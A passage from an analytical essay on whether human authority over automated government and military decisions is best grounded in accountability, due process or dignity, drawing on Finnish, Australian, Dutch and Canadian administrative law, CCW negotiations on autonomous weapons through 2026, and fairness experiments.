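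Parliament can settle by law whether a computer may make a minister's decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions for the Secretary of State, provided an officer is responsible for its operation. That officer must answer for whether the computer is run properly, which is a much narrower duty than answering for why a particular claimant lost her benefit.

Legislators can also require a minister to decide personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had considered the order to detain him when the law required the Secretary of State to do so. Administrative Law Matters, a blog by the legal scholar Paul Daly, discusses a 2023 Australian case about a power that the immigration minister had to use personally. Officials had been screening out requests under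 the minister's guidelines, so some never reached the minister. The High Court held that the officials, though human and following instructions, had exceeded their powers.

A clause of this kind would write the strictest version of the human-authority norm into law, but it is less clear when to expect one. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* cites conflicting cases on whether the gravity of a decision is itself a reason to require the minister to make it personally.

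Ministerial responsibility also depends on somebody asking the minister the right question, and members of parliament can hardly ask about a system they have not been told about. British officials use automated systems in asylum cases and to categorise prisoners, among other things. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) finds that Parliament and the courts are poorly equipped to examine these systems.

### Finland's objection

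Finland has no constitutional court. Instead, the Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet in Swedish) checks bills against the constitution. The committee consists of members of parliament, advised by law professors.

Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes each official answer for the lawfulness of what they do in office. An official who presents a case to a superior also answers for the resulting decision, unless they recorded their disagreement. Anyone harmed by an unlawful act can seek damages and the official's punishment. Finnish officials are therefore personally, and sometimes criminally, accountable, while a British minister is held to account mostly through questioning.

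In 2018 the government proposed letting the Finnish Immigration Service decide some cases without human involvement. It argued that automation would reduce mistakes and prevent abuse of discretion, because a program cannot choose to ignore the law. On accountability, it pointed out that the experts who wrote the program's rules, and could change them, were also officials. The committee rejected the accountability argument in Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 62/2018 rd* (2018), signed in February 2019. It held that such "indirect" accountability for a decision did not satisfy section 118.

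The bill lapsed at the election, and the next one made the director-general of the immigration service answerable for every automated decision. The committee's second opinion, *Utlåtande GrUU 7/2019 rd* (2019), described this arrangement as imaginary and contrived. The bill did not make clear which acts the director-general would answer for when no human directly controlled the decisions. A criminal court would need to know this, because the law must define an offence precisely enough for people to foresee when they are committing one. Naming the director-general alone also suggested that nobody else was accountable.

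The committee wanted close supervision of the automated procedure, legal checks on it and a link to the duties that particular officials actually perform, but it did not demand that a human decide every case. Parliament's ombudsman made a similar complaint about the tax administration, which made "process owners" answer for automated decisions.

The committee based its limits on automated decisions on a different part of the constitution, the guarantee of good administration, which includes the right to be heard. It thought automation unsuitable for decisions that involve wide discretion. In immigration cases, it would accept automation for granting a request that affected nobody else, since a person whose request is granted has little need of a hearing. To automate other immigration decisions, the government would have to specify situations that left no discretion. Due process therefore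 did more than the country's unusually strict accountability rule to determine which cases stayed with humans.

### What Finnish machines may now decide

The committee asked for general legislation, and parliament approved it in February 2023. According to *Automated decision-making*, a notice from the pension insurer Varma, the law took effect that May and gave existing systems 18 months to comply.

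An authority may now let a machine decide a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. People must write the system's rules in advance. As Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) explain in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, systems that learn from data may assist an official but not make the decision. Unless the machine simply granted a request, the person affected must be able to ask for a free reconsideration. With narrow exceptions, a human must carry it out.

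These conditions still leave many decisions to machines. In *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd* (2022), its opinion on the new law, the committee noted that the tax administration was already making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, and the social insurance agency about 70,000 to stop people's housing allowance. Stopping a housing allowance is a consequential decision, but a machine may make it if the rules leave no room for judgment. Finland reserves decisions for humans according to how much discretion they involve rather than how much harm they can do.

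The law requires an agency to record who is responsible for writing the rules, testing the system, checking its results and approving its use. Employees and contractors who are not civil servants face the same criminal liability as civil servants when they do this work.

In October 2024 the KEHA Centre, which supports Finland's employment offices, decided to automate some of the statements on which unemployment benefit depends. The published decision, *Automated decision-making* (2024), names the head of unit who proposed the system and the director who approved it. If a jobseeker volunteers an explanation, the case goes to an official. The agency must be able to show, for at least five years, which rules settled a case and where an official took part. A jobseeker can challenge the result in their own case, but nobody can appeal against the decision to introduce the system.

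Automated decisions can still involve some discretion. The KEHA Centre cites the government's explanation that a machine may apply even a loosely worded law if the agency always resolves that type of case in the same way. The program then repeats a judgement somebody once made, applying it to people whose circumstances that person never considered. The committee had warned that the draft law made the legality of automation depend on the agency's own prior assessment.

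According to PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, the legislation does not treat a decision as automated if the system drafts it and an officer checks and finalises the draft. That is reasonable if the officer really checks, but an agency could avoid the stricter rules for automated decisions by having an officer hurriedly sign the drafts.

Hirvonen (2023) questions the whole approach in *Just accountability structures*. Research into accidents suggests that the threat of punishing individuals makes organisations worse at learning from mistakes, so Hirvonen asks whether accountability could rely more on compensation and shared lessons. The Finnish law carefully sets out which official is responsible for what, but is less thorough about whom officials are accountable to. Two researchers who read all the submissions on the law found citizens' views "conspicuously absent", according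 to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*.

Even so, Finland is the best evidence so far that a norm of human authority over AI can work when it is attached to accountability. A committee with real power stopped the government twice, and the government rewrote the law. Sweden has a similar legal tradition but made only minor changes to its administrative law, as Mäntylä and colleagues point out. Section 118 probably explains much of the difference.

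### Deeming provisions and the Pintarich ruling

Australian legislators chose the solution that the Finnish committee had rejected. Several federal laws, including those on migration and social security, let a minister or department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and contain a deeming provision that treats those decisions as that person's own.

A deeming provision helps the person affected, because it gives them a decision to appeal against and someone to sue. A taxpayer called Pintarich had no such provision to rely on. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a computer-generated letter in which it agreed to accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid, and the tax office later asked for more interest. It explained that the official who had entered his details into a template had not meant to waive the additional interest.

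In 2018 the Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter, so the tax office had not made a decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the law must recognise that decisions can now happen without human mental input.

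The citizen lost under the majority's test, even though the test appears to support the human-authority norm by meaning that a machine cannot decide anything by itself. An agency that can disown its computer's letters has less reason to check them. Kerr's view would have bound the tax office by what its letter said.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared the fortnightly earnings that claimants reported with the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office. When the two did not match, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

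A student might earn A$13,000 over the summer and nothing during term, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would show her earning A$500 a fortnight all year, so she would seem to have cheated. The law required the department to use her actual earnings in each fortnight, but the department expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. At its height, the new system started about 20,000 investigations a week, roughly as many as officials had previously carried out in a year.

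When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the debts unlawfully claimed from some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no change was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects this finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

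No minister resigned from the government over Robodebt, and Morrison became prime minister in 2018 while it was still running. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Most had already left. Taxpayers bore most of the consequences, because the government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in the first settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

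Social security law already contained a deeming provision when the scheme began. The provision could identify a legal decision-maker, but it did not make that person check whether the sums were lawful.

The commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions that would require plain explanations, provide a clear route to review and let outside experts inspect the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit these systems. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, and began consulting on the framework in November 2024. It has also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how officials make decisions. Most of these reforms protect due process, and they do not require a human to make each decision.

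### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch ministers resigned after the tax authority spent years wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered them to repay the money, often tens of thousands of euros for a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The authority used an algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and having a foreign nationality raised a person's risk score. Hirvonen cites a digital rights group's account of families who lost jobs and homes, and of marriages that broke up.

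A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". On 15 January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned. Ministerial responsibility thus extended even to several members who had never handled childcare benefits. Prosecutors had announced earlier that month that they would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

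The ministers lost less by resigning than it appears. An election was already due in March, they stayed on as caretakers until a new government was formed, and Rutte led that government too. Many parents were still waiting for compensation years later. The resignation did publicly establish that the state was to blame, which the parents had been unable to prove on their own, but only after they had been harmed.

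The affair is also evidence against simply adding a human to the process. Civil servants took part in these decisions, so the Dutch system might have met even the strictest version of the human-authority norm on paper. But the officials who reviewed high-risk applications could not see why the algorithm had selected an application. The main fault was a harsh reading of the law, which officials applied and judges upheld for years.

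### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government tried to settle the role of humans in automated decisions before a scandal arose. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires a department to complete a questionnaire about each planned system. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how seriously its decisions could affect people's rights, health or finances and how easily those effects could be reversed. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

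Of these governments' policies, the directive comes closest to the human-authority norm as its advocates state it, because whether it requires a human depends on how serious the decision is. It cites accountability and procedural fairness among the principles it serves. Senior officials must approve the riskier systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve those at the highest level.

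The directive has two obvious weaknesses. Each department scores its own system, which gives it a reason to answer the questionnaire optimistically. The directive is also an internal policy without the force of an act of parliament, so a later government could relax it without new legislation, and its penalties are mostly matters of staff discipline and management.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet and take charge of public procurement, an area notorious for corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. The state's information society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026).

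The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and promised to challenge it in the Constitutional Court. Under the constitution, a minister must be eligible to stand for parliament, which a program is not. In a video shown to parliament, Diella replied that the constitution mentions duties and accountability but not flesh and blood.

The president's decree on the new government avoided the problem by making Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. In law, then, Diella is a tool of the prime minister with a ministerial title, and he answers for it. Even a government keen to be the first with a machine in cabinet had to name a person responsible for it, which suggests that people widely accept the basic demand for accountability.

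A year after Diella's appointment, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it over alleged bid-rigging, as ABC Color reported in *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Critics, including Sula (2026) in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called the project a smokescreen for corruption. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a machine that takes no bribes does not remove the opportunity for bribery, because people choose what goes into a procurement system and who runs it.

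Rama has not changed his argument. He told the UN General Assembly that same month that he had created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He too appeals to accountability, but in support of the machine.

### Answering for a decision nobody made

The Finnish director-general, the Australian department head and Rama would all satisfy the loosest version of the norm, because each is an identifiable person whom others can question about a machine's decisions. The main difficulty with accountability as a host norm is that it requires someone to answer for the decisions, and a legislature can designate that person in one clause while the machine keeps making them.

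Defenders of the norm reply that nobody can properly answer for a decision they could not understand or change. Tasioulas's distinction between answering for a system and answering for a particular decision supports them, and the Finnish committee reasoned much as they do. Sales applies a similar test, which requires officials who rely on a machine's output to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to have considered all the relevant data.

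This reply seems compatible with *Carltona*, even though ministers have always answered for decisions they knew nothing about. A minister who faces a complaint can send for the file, ask the official for an explanation and often have the decision changed. When a machine is involved, this requires an official who can trace its result and overrule it, as in the example of the disability office.

The reply is convincing in that form, and it rules out a decision-maker in name only and a system that nobody can explain. But the Finnish tax administration can meet the requirement for millions of automated decisions, because people wrote the rules and can trace how each rule was applied.

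Those who wanted more human involvement than this usually appealed to due process. Sales, for instance, argues that a hearing gives people the experience of "being listened to by a fellow human being", and he traces that value to dignity. The disputes in Finland and Australia, however, were about lawfulness, fair procedure and who was to blame, and dignity played little part in them.

Officials who can understand and change a decision may still fail to correct it. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and government lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began. Several people could have stopped the scheme but did not do so for four years.

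## Treaty talks: which arguments survived on autonomous weapons

Finland and Australia each decided for themselves who should answer for a machine's decisions. Governments have been trying to agree on a common rule for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which they had earlier banned blinding lasers. Campaigners have tried to attach a requirement of human control to several older norms. Because diplomats have kept rewriting the same text, we can check which of these arguments were still in it at the end.

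Due process plays almost no part in these talks, because nobody proposes giving soldiers notice and a hearing before attacking them. Campaigners chose between dignity, accountability and the principle of distinction, which they had used successfully against landmines.

### Why campaigners reused the landmine argument

Rosert and Sauer recount in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the earliest warnings about these weapons were largely about the danger to civilians. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control opened its founding statement with the dangers to peace, international security and civilians. When Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2011, it mainly wanted to know whether the weapons were "inherently indiscriminate". It went on to coordinate the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2012. In a report that year,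 it called distinction, the requirement to distinguish civilians from combatants, arguably the "bedrock principle" of the law of war.

Campaigners had good reasons to choose this argument. It had already worked against mines and cluster munitions. It also let them say that autonomous weapons were unlawful under a rule every army accepted, so a treaty would only spell out what governments had agreed to long ago. And it was plausible. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a hunter or a farmer guarding his animals, and an observer can't tell which without knowing something about the place and how people live there, which no sensor measures directly.

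The comparison with landmines has a weakness, though. A simple pressure mine can never tell a soldier from a child, but an autonomous weapon's ability to do so depends on its software, which engineers can improve.

### Rosert and Sauer's advice

Rosert and Sauer shared the campaigners' doubts about the machines of 2019 but advised them not to rely on the argument from distinction. If engineers ever built a weapon that could reliably recognise civilians, the argument would count in its favour. Opponents of a ban were already making this point, which drew campaigners into long disputes about hypothetical machines. The argument also left room for half-measures, such as allowing the weapons on the high seas, where there are few civilians. And it implied that a machine does nothing wrong if it kills only soldiers, which Rosert and Sauer reject.

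An alternative argument starts from the claim that only humans should make life and death decisions on the battlefield, because a machine that kills people, including soldiers, violates their dignity. Its advantage as a campaign message is that improving a weapon's sensors does not address the objection.

Critics object that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that the law of war already depends on vague terms, including "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". Their reply is fair, although military lawyers have had decades to give those terms a working meaning.

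Another objection is that it makes no difference to a dead soldier whether a person or a machine fired. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death is arbitrary if nobody decided on it, but they put more weight on the effect on the society that sends the machines. They fear that if none of its members has to bear the burden of killing, that society will lose touch with basic humanitarian norms.

Some critics also think the proposal sets morality against law unnecessarily, since the Martens clause connects the two. The clause dates from the Hague conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under a compromise proposed by the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens, people whom no treaty covers still have the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that killing by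 algorithm offends the public conscience and that this justifies a new law. Rosert and Sauer consider this argument worthwhile but risky, because lawyers disagree about what the clause does, and the campaign would end up in another legal dispute.

The most awkward objection to the dignity argument is that the talks are held under the CCW, which deals with the law of war, and dignity is not a central idea in that law. Rosert and Sauer concede this but reply that the talks may well move elsewhere, and that dignity carries more weight with the public and in bodies such as the UN General Assembly.

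A year later, in their comparison of autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to stay in the CCW and press it to decide by majority vote. They still wanted dignity to come first. The two recommendations fit together poorly, since by their own account an appeal to dignity has the least effect in the CCW.

The comparison looks at how campaigners present an issue, whom they recruit and which institution they choose. The campaign against autonomous weapons recruited well. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, the two gatekeepers that had neglected depleted uranium, both joined, and governments almost unanimously credit civil society with getting the issue onto the UN's agenda. Presenting the issue was harder, because a good message is simple, concrete and emotional, and autonomy is an abstract property of a machine that is more difficult to picture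 than a missing leg or blindness.

Rosert and Sauer also wanted the campaign to change its demand from a ban on a type of weapon to a duty to keep humans in control. A ban has to define the weapons it covers, which is hard when armies can add autonomy to an existing drone or missile by updating its software. A duty of control could apply to all of these weapons. It would also make the norm of human authority explicit, whereas a ban on certain machines only implies it.

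A later argument is that strong stigmatization can backfire. Campaigners against mines could shame the governments that kept them without endangering the Ottawa treaty, which did not require those governments' votes, but a body that works by consensus cannot adopt a treaty over their objections. Some armies already own weapons that fit the description of an autonomous weapon, such as Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it finds a target. A government that agreed such weapons were an affront to humanity would be condemning its own arsenal, so it has good reason to insist on a definition that excludes its weapons.

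Something like this happened in 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, some delegations wanted to define autonomous weapons by their purpose or primary function, and the chair had to state for the record that only a system's capability counted. But governments argue over definitions in most arms talks, including those on weapons that nobody has stigmatized, so this is weak evidence that the campaign's language caused the dispute.

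### The texts from 2018 to 2026

In August 2018 the CCW's expert group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Rosert and Sauer count five about law and none that mentions dignity. The group did agree that "ethical perspectives" should guide its work, alongside international law. In 2019 it added an eleventh principle, that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that armies use the weapons lawfully. That interaction could be anything from approving each shot to writing the software. Under another principle, states should consider how the new technology might help armies obey the law of war. Rosert and Sauer expected this idea to undermine the argument from distinction.

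In 2023 CCW members asked the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. The November 2024 version described human control and judgement as essential and prohibited the use of weapons that operated without them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

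A year later that prohibition was gone. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), held that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law, including the principle of distinction. It then listed what states "should" do. A human should assess the legal obligations, for example, and commanders should limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and how many attacks it makes. They should also give "due regard" to ethical considerations.

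The demand had therefore changed from a ban to a duty, as Rosert and Sauer had recommended. But the duty was based on the law of war, with human control as a means of complying with that law. If a machine could comply without supervision, the main clause gave no further reason to keep a human involved.

The December draft did not mention dignity. The closest it came was the Martens clause, which the drafters took almost word for word from the CCW's preamble. They placed it among the statements of existing law, so it created no new obligations.

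The chair turned the draft into a report in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's sections on human control and on predictable, reliable weapons. It regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature. Tanks and warships are military by nature, whereas a civilian bus that has carried troops may be a lawful target only temporarily, and may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

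The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the two countries forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), drawing on the same story, reports that the two countries also had two other requirements deleted, that ethics be considered and that the weapons work predictably and reliably. The UN's cameras were off and observers had left the room. Each of the two delegations had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most others, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

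In a smaller change, delegates were now discussing "control and human judgement", with "human" attached only to the second noun. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching it to both. The chair was still using "control and human judgement" when he presented the finished report. Without "human", "control" could include a timer or a boundary on a map.

The table traces each idea through the texts.

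| Idea | Guiding principles, 2018 and 2019 | Chair's drafts, 2024 and 2025 | Report of September 2026 | What states cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Absent | Absent in December 2025, apart from the Martens clause's "principles of humanity" | Not among the subjects the chair listed | Nothing to cut |
| Distinction | Covered only by a general reference to the law of war | Named, with proportionality and precautions | The law of war applies, with related prohibitions | The limit to targets military by nature; predictable and reliable operation |
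| Ethics | "Ethical perspectives" guide the talks | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Duty removed | The duty to consider ethics |
| Human judgement and control | "Human-machine interaction", added in 2019 | 2024: a ban on weapons without it. 2025: needed to obey the law | "Control and human judgement" | The 2024 ban; human review of targets; "human" before "control" |
| Accountability | Machines cannot take it over | Machines cannot take over responsibility or accountability | Measures on both | No reported cuts |

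Delegates did not agree on what the surviving words meant, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" On the last day, Türkiye said for the record that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that "control and human judgement" set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. Yet in his 2025 revision, the chair had moved human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes.

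### How the accountability clause fared

The argument that accountability cannot pass to a machine lasted better than any other argument for human involvement. It was in the principles of 2018 and 2019 and was still in the draft of December 2025. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the clause's retention. The chair later listed responsibility and accountability among the subjects on which the group had reached consensus, and the reported cuts of September did not include the clause.

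The wording of the principle on human responsibility did change. In 2018 it was that humans must retain responsibility for "decisions on the use of weapons systems", because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. That could be read as a demand that humans make those decisions. By December 2025, the wording was that states and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for "their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). This makes people answerable for whatever they decided. A commander who releases a swarm of drones over a town answers for releasing it, but the clause does not require anyone to have chosen the people the drones kill.

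Stop Killer Robots went further in the same statement, arguing that people can be held meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. This is a clear example of attaching a demand for human control to a principle that everyone in the room accepted. The Finnish committee had reasoned in much the same way, but it had the backing of the constitution and could make the government rewrite its bill, while Stop Killer Robots could only ask for change.

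The clause probably lasted because it requires little change from armies. The law of war already places its duties on states and people, not weapons, so governments that opposed new rules could accept the clause as a description of existing law. Russia took a similar position on human control at a September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said human control was important for obeying the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes.

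### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that 42 states were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028. That same month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

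*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to Schialer's proposal. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but his account is detailed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported the proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Delegates had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.

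Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions into the night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they were offering to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports. The result could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, but any one state can block a treaty.

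### The argument, the voting rule and the opponents

The November conference gives little support to the view that the campaigners chose the wrong argument and should have listened to Rosert and Sauer. By Løvold's account, delegates on the last night were arguing about whether to negotiate and whether the result would bind them, and no longer about whether machines can recognise civilians or offend human dignity. By then the campaign had persuaded 98 states, well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third. The CCW has nearly 130 members, so that much support might well have been enough under the two-thirds rule that produced the mine ban.

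The consensus rule does not explain the outcome by itself either, since the same body banned blinding lasers under the same rule. No member blocked that ban because armies gave up little by accepting it, whereas AI is already very useful to them. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A chatbot that suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, but requiring humans to review its suggestions could slow down an army that works this way.

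The two main opponents also raised objections that no choice of host norm would have removed. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Rosert and Sauer had predicted this reply to the argument from distinction, but Russia could make it against almost any proposed limit. The United States has objected to international rules as such. When it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of a "path of creating a global governance" regime, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

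On the whole, the demands a clause in the September draft made on armies are a better predictor of its survival than the norm behind it. Every clause faced the same opponents under the same voting rule, yet accountability lasted and the duty to consider ethics did not. That would be good evidence that accountability is the better norm to attach human authority to if the clauses had not also differed in how much they asked of an army. The United States and Russia had the requirement of predictable and reliable operation removed, even though it supported the principle of distinction, the best established of all these norms. They also had the human review of targets removed. Both requirements would have limited how armies use these weapons.

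Ethics is the exception. "Due regard" for ethical considerations would barely have constrained an army, since a commander could have considered ethics and then done as planned. The most likely explanation is that government lawyers dislike a standard with no fixed legal meaning, because they cannot tell what someone might later claim it requires. They would probably object to dignity for the same reason, which supports the critics who told Rosert and Sauer that the CCW was the wrong place for arguments from dignity.

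The campaign has never put dignity first, so whether the argument would do better in another forum is untested, but there are signs of a shift. When the ICRC defended a ban on weapons that target people in its August paper, its main argument was the risk of unlawful attacks, for example on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Two weeks after the conference, its blog renewed the call in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a title that reflects Rosert and Sauer's emphasis on dignity.

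Løvold thinks that governments serious about the problem must now pursue rules outside the CCW. There they could vote, and the choice of argument would probably matter more, because they would be writing for the public and undecided states rather than for Russian and American lawyers. But the treaty would probably begin without Russia and the United States, which did most to weaken the September text. The mine ban suggests that such a treaty can still restrain countries that don't join, but also that members may leave once they think they need the weapon.

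### Nuclear weapons

The strictest version of the human-authority norm has gained acceptance more easily for nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use these weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The reasons given at Lima did not include dignity or accountability. The White House's account of the meeting put the sentence about nuclear weapons beside one about considering the risks of military AI carefully and developing it in a "prudent and responsible" way. The reasoning was probably that a computer that mistakes a flock of birds for an incoming missile could start a war neither side wants, so each government is safer if the other keeps a person in charge. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted, because no president is eager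 to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

This case counts against the idea that the norm must be attached to an older one. Two rivals accepted its strictest version out of self-interest, without an older norm or a treaty. That self-interest does not extend to drones, because a commander whose drones wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones do not. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the human before the other does. The statement also included no way to check that the two governments keep their word, and it did not define human control. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning still makes the decision but has little opportunity to find out whether the warning is true.

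## Experiments and surveys: which reasons move people

If governments write a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, its supporters will have to persuade voters and undecided states. Rosert and Sauer expect an appeal to dignity to do this best. Researchers have been testing claims of this kind, mostly with vignette experiments. Participants are randomly assigned to read one version of a short story about a decision, and the versions differ in one detail, such as whether a judge or an algorithm decides. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers should come from that detail. However, participants usually judge a decision about a fictional person and have nothing at stake themselves.

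### Being heard by a machine

In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley described an experiment in which an experimenter set students a work target. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, others gave it only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. People evidently value a hearing for more than its effect on the result, as Tasioulas maintains, though this experiment tested only hearings given by a human.

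Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether a hearing still matters to people when the listener is a machine. Each of 1,710 Americans read one story in which a man called John Smith was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, and participants read that the decider was highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. When an algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

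Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average gave the algorithm 0.47 points less than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points, and reasoning that people could follow added 0.31. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, a hearing added 0.29, and reasoning that people could follow added 0.30. The researchers found no clear evidence that a hearing did more for a human judge than for an algorithm.

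An algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned in a way people could follow was rated about as fair as a human judge who did neither. A human judge who did both was still rated fairer, so the result matters less for courts, where hearings are normal, than for offices that decide thousands of cases on paper. Such an office could make its decisions seem fairer by giving people a hearing before a machine.

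This complicates the argument that the right to be heard implies a human decider, because these participants valued the right even when no human was listening.

Participants' preference for the human also seemed to rest more on accuracy and thoroughness than on the chance to speak. The researchers asked them how accurate and thorough the decider was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had a good chance to speak. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the fairness gap, thoroughness 27%, understanding 12% and the chance to speak only 2%. These percentages are much less certain than the gap, because nobody assigned the beliefs at random, and someone who simply dislikes algorithms may rate them lower on everything. The four beliefs leave nearly a third of the gap unexplained. Some of that could be a concern for dignity, which the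 researchers did not ask about, or unfamiliarity with AI. The experiments ran in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked with a chatbot.

### How much human involvement people want

Most real systems combine a machine with a person. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added a third kind of decider, a human who considers an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, this arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely examined the case. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), participants also rated mixed decisions about as fair as purely human ones.

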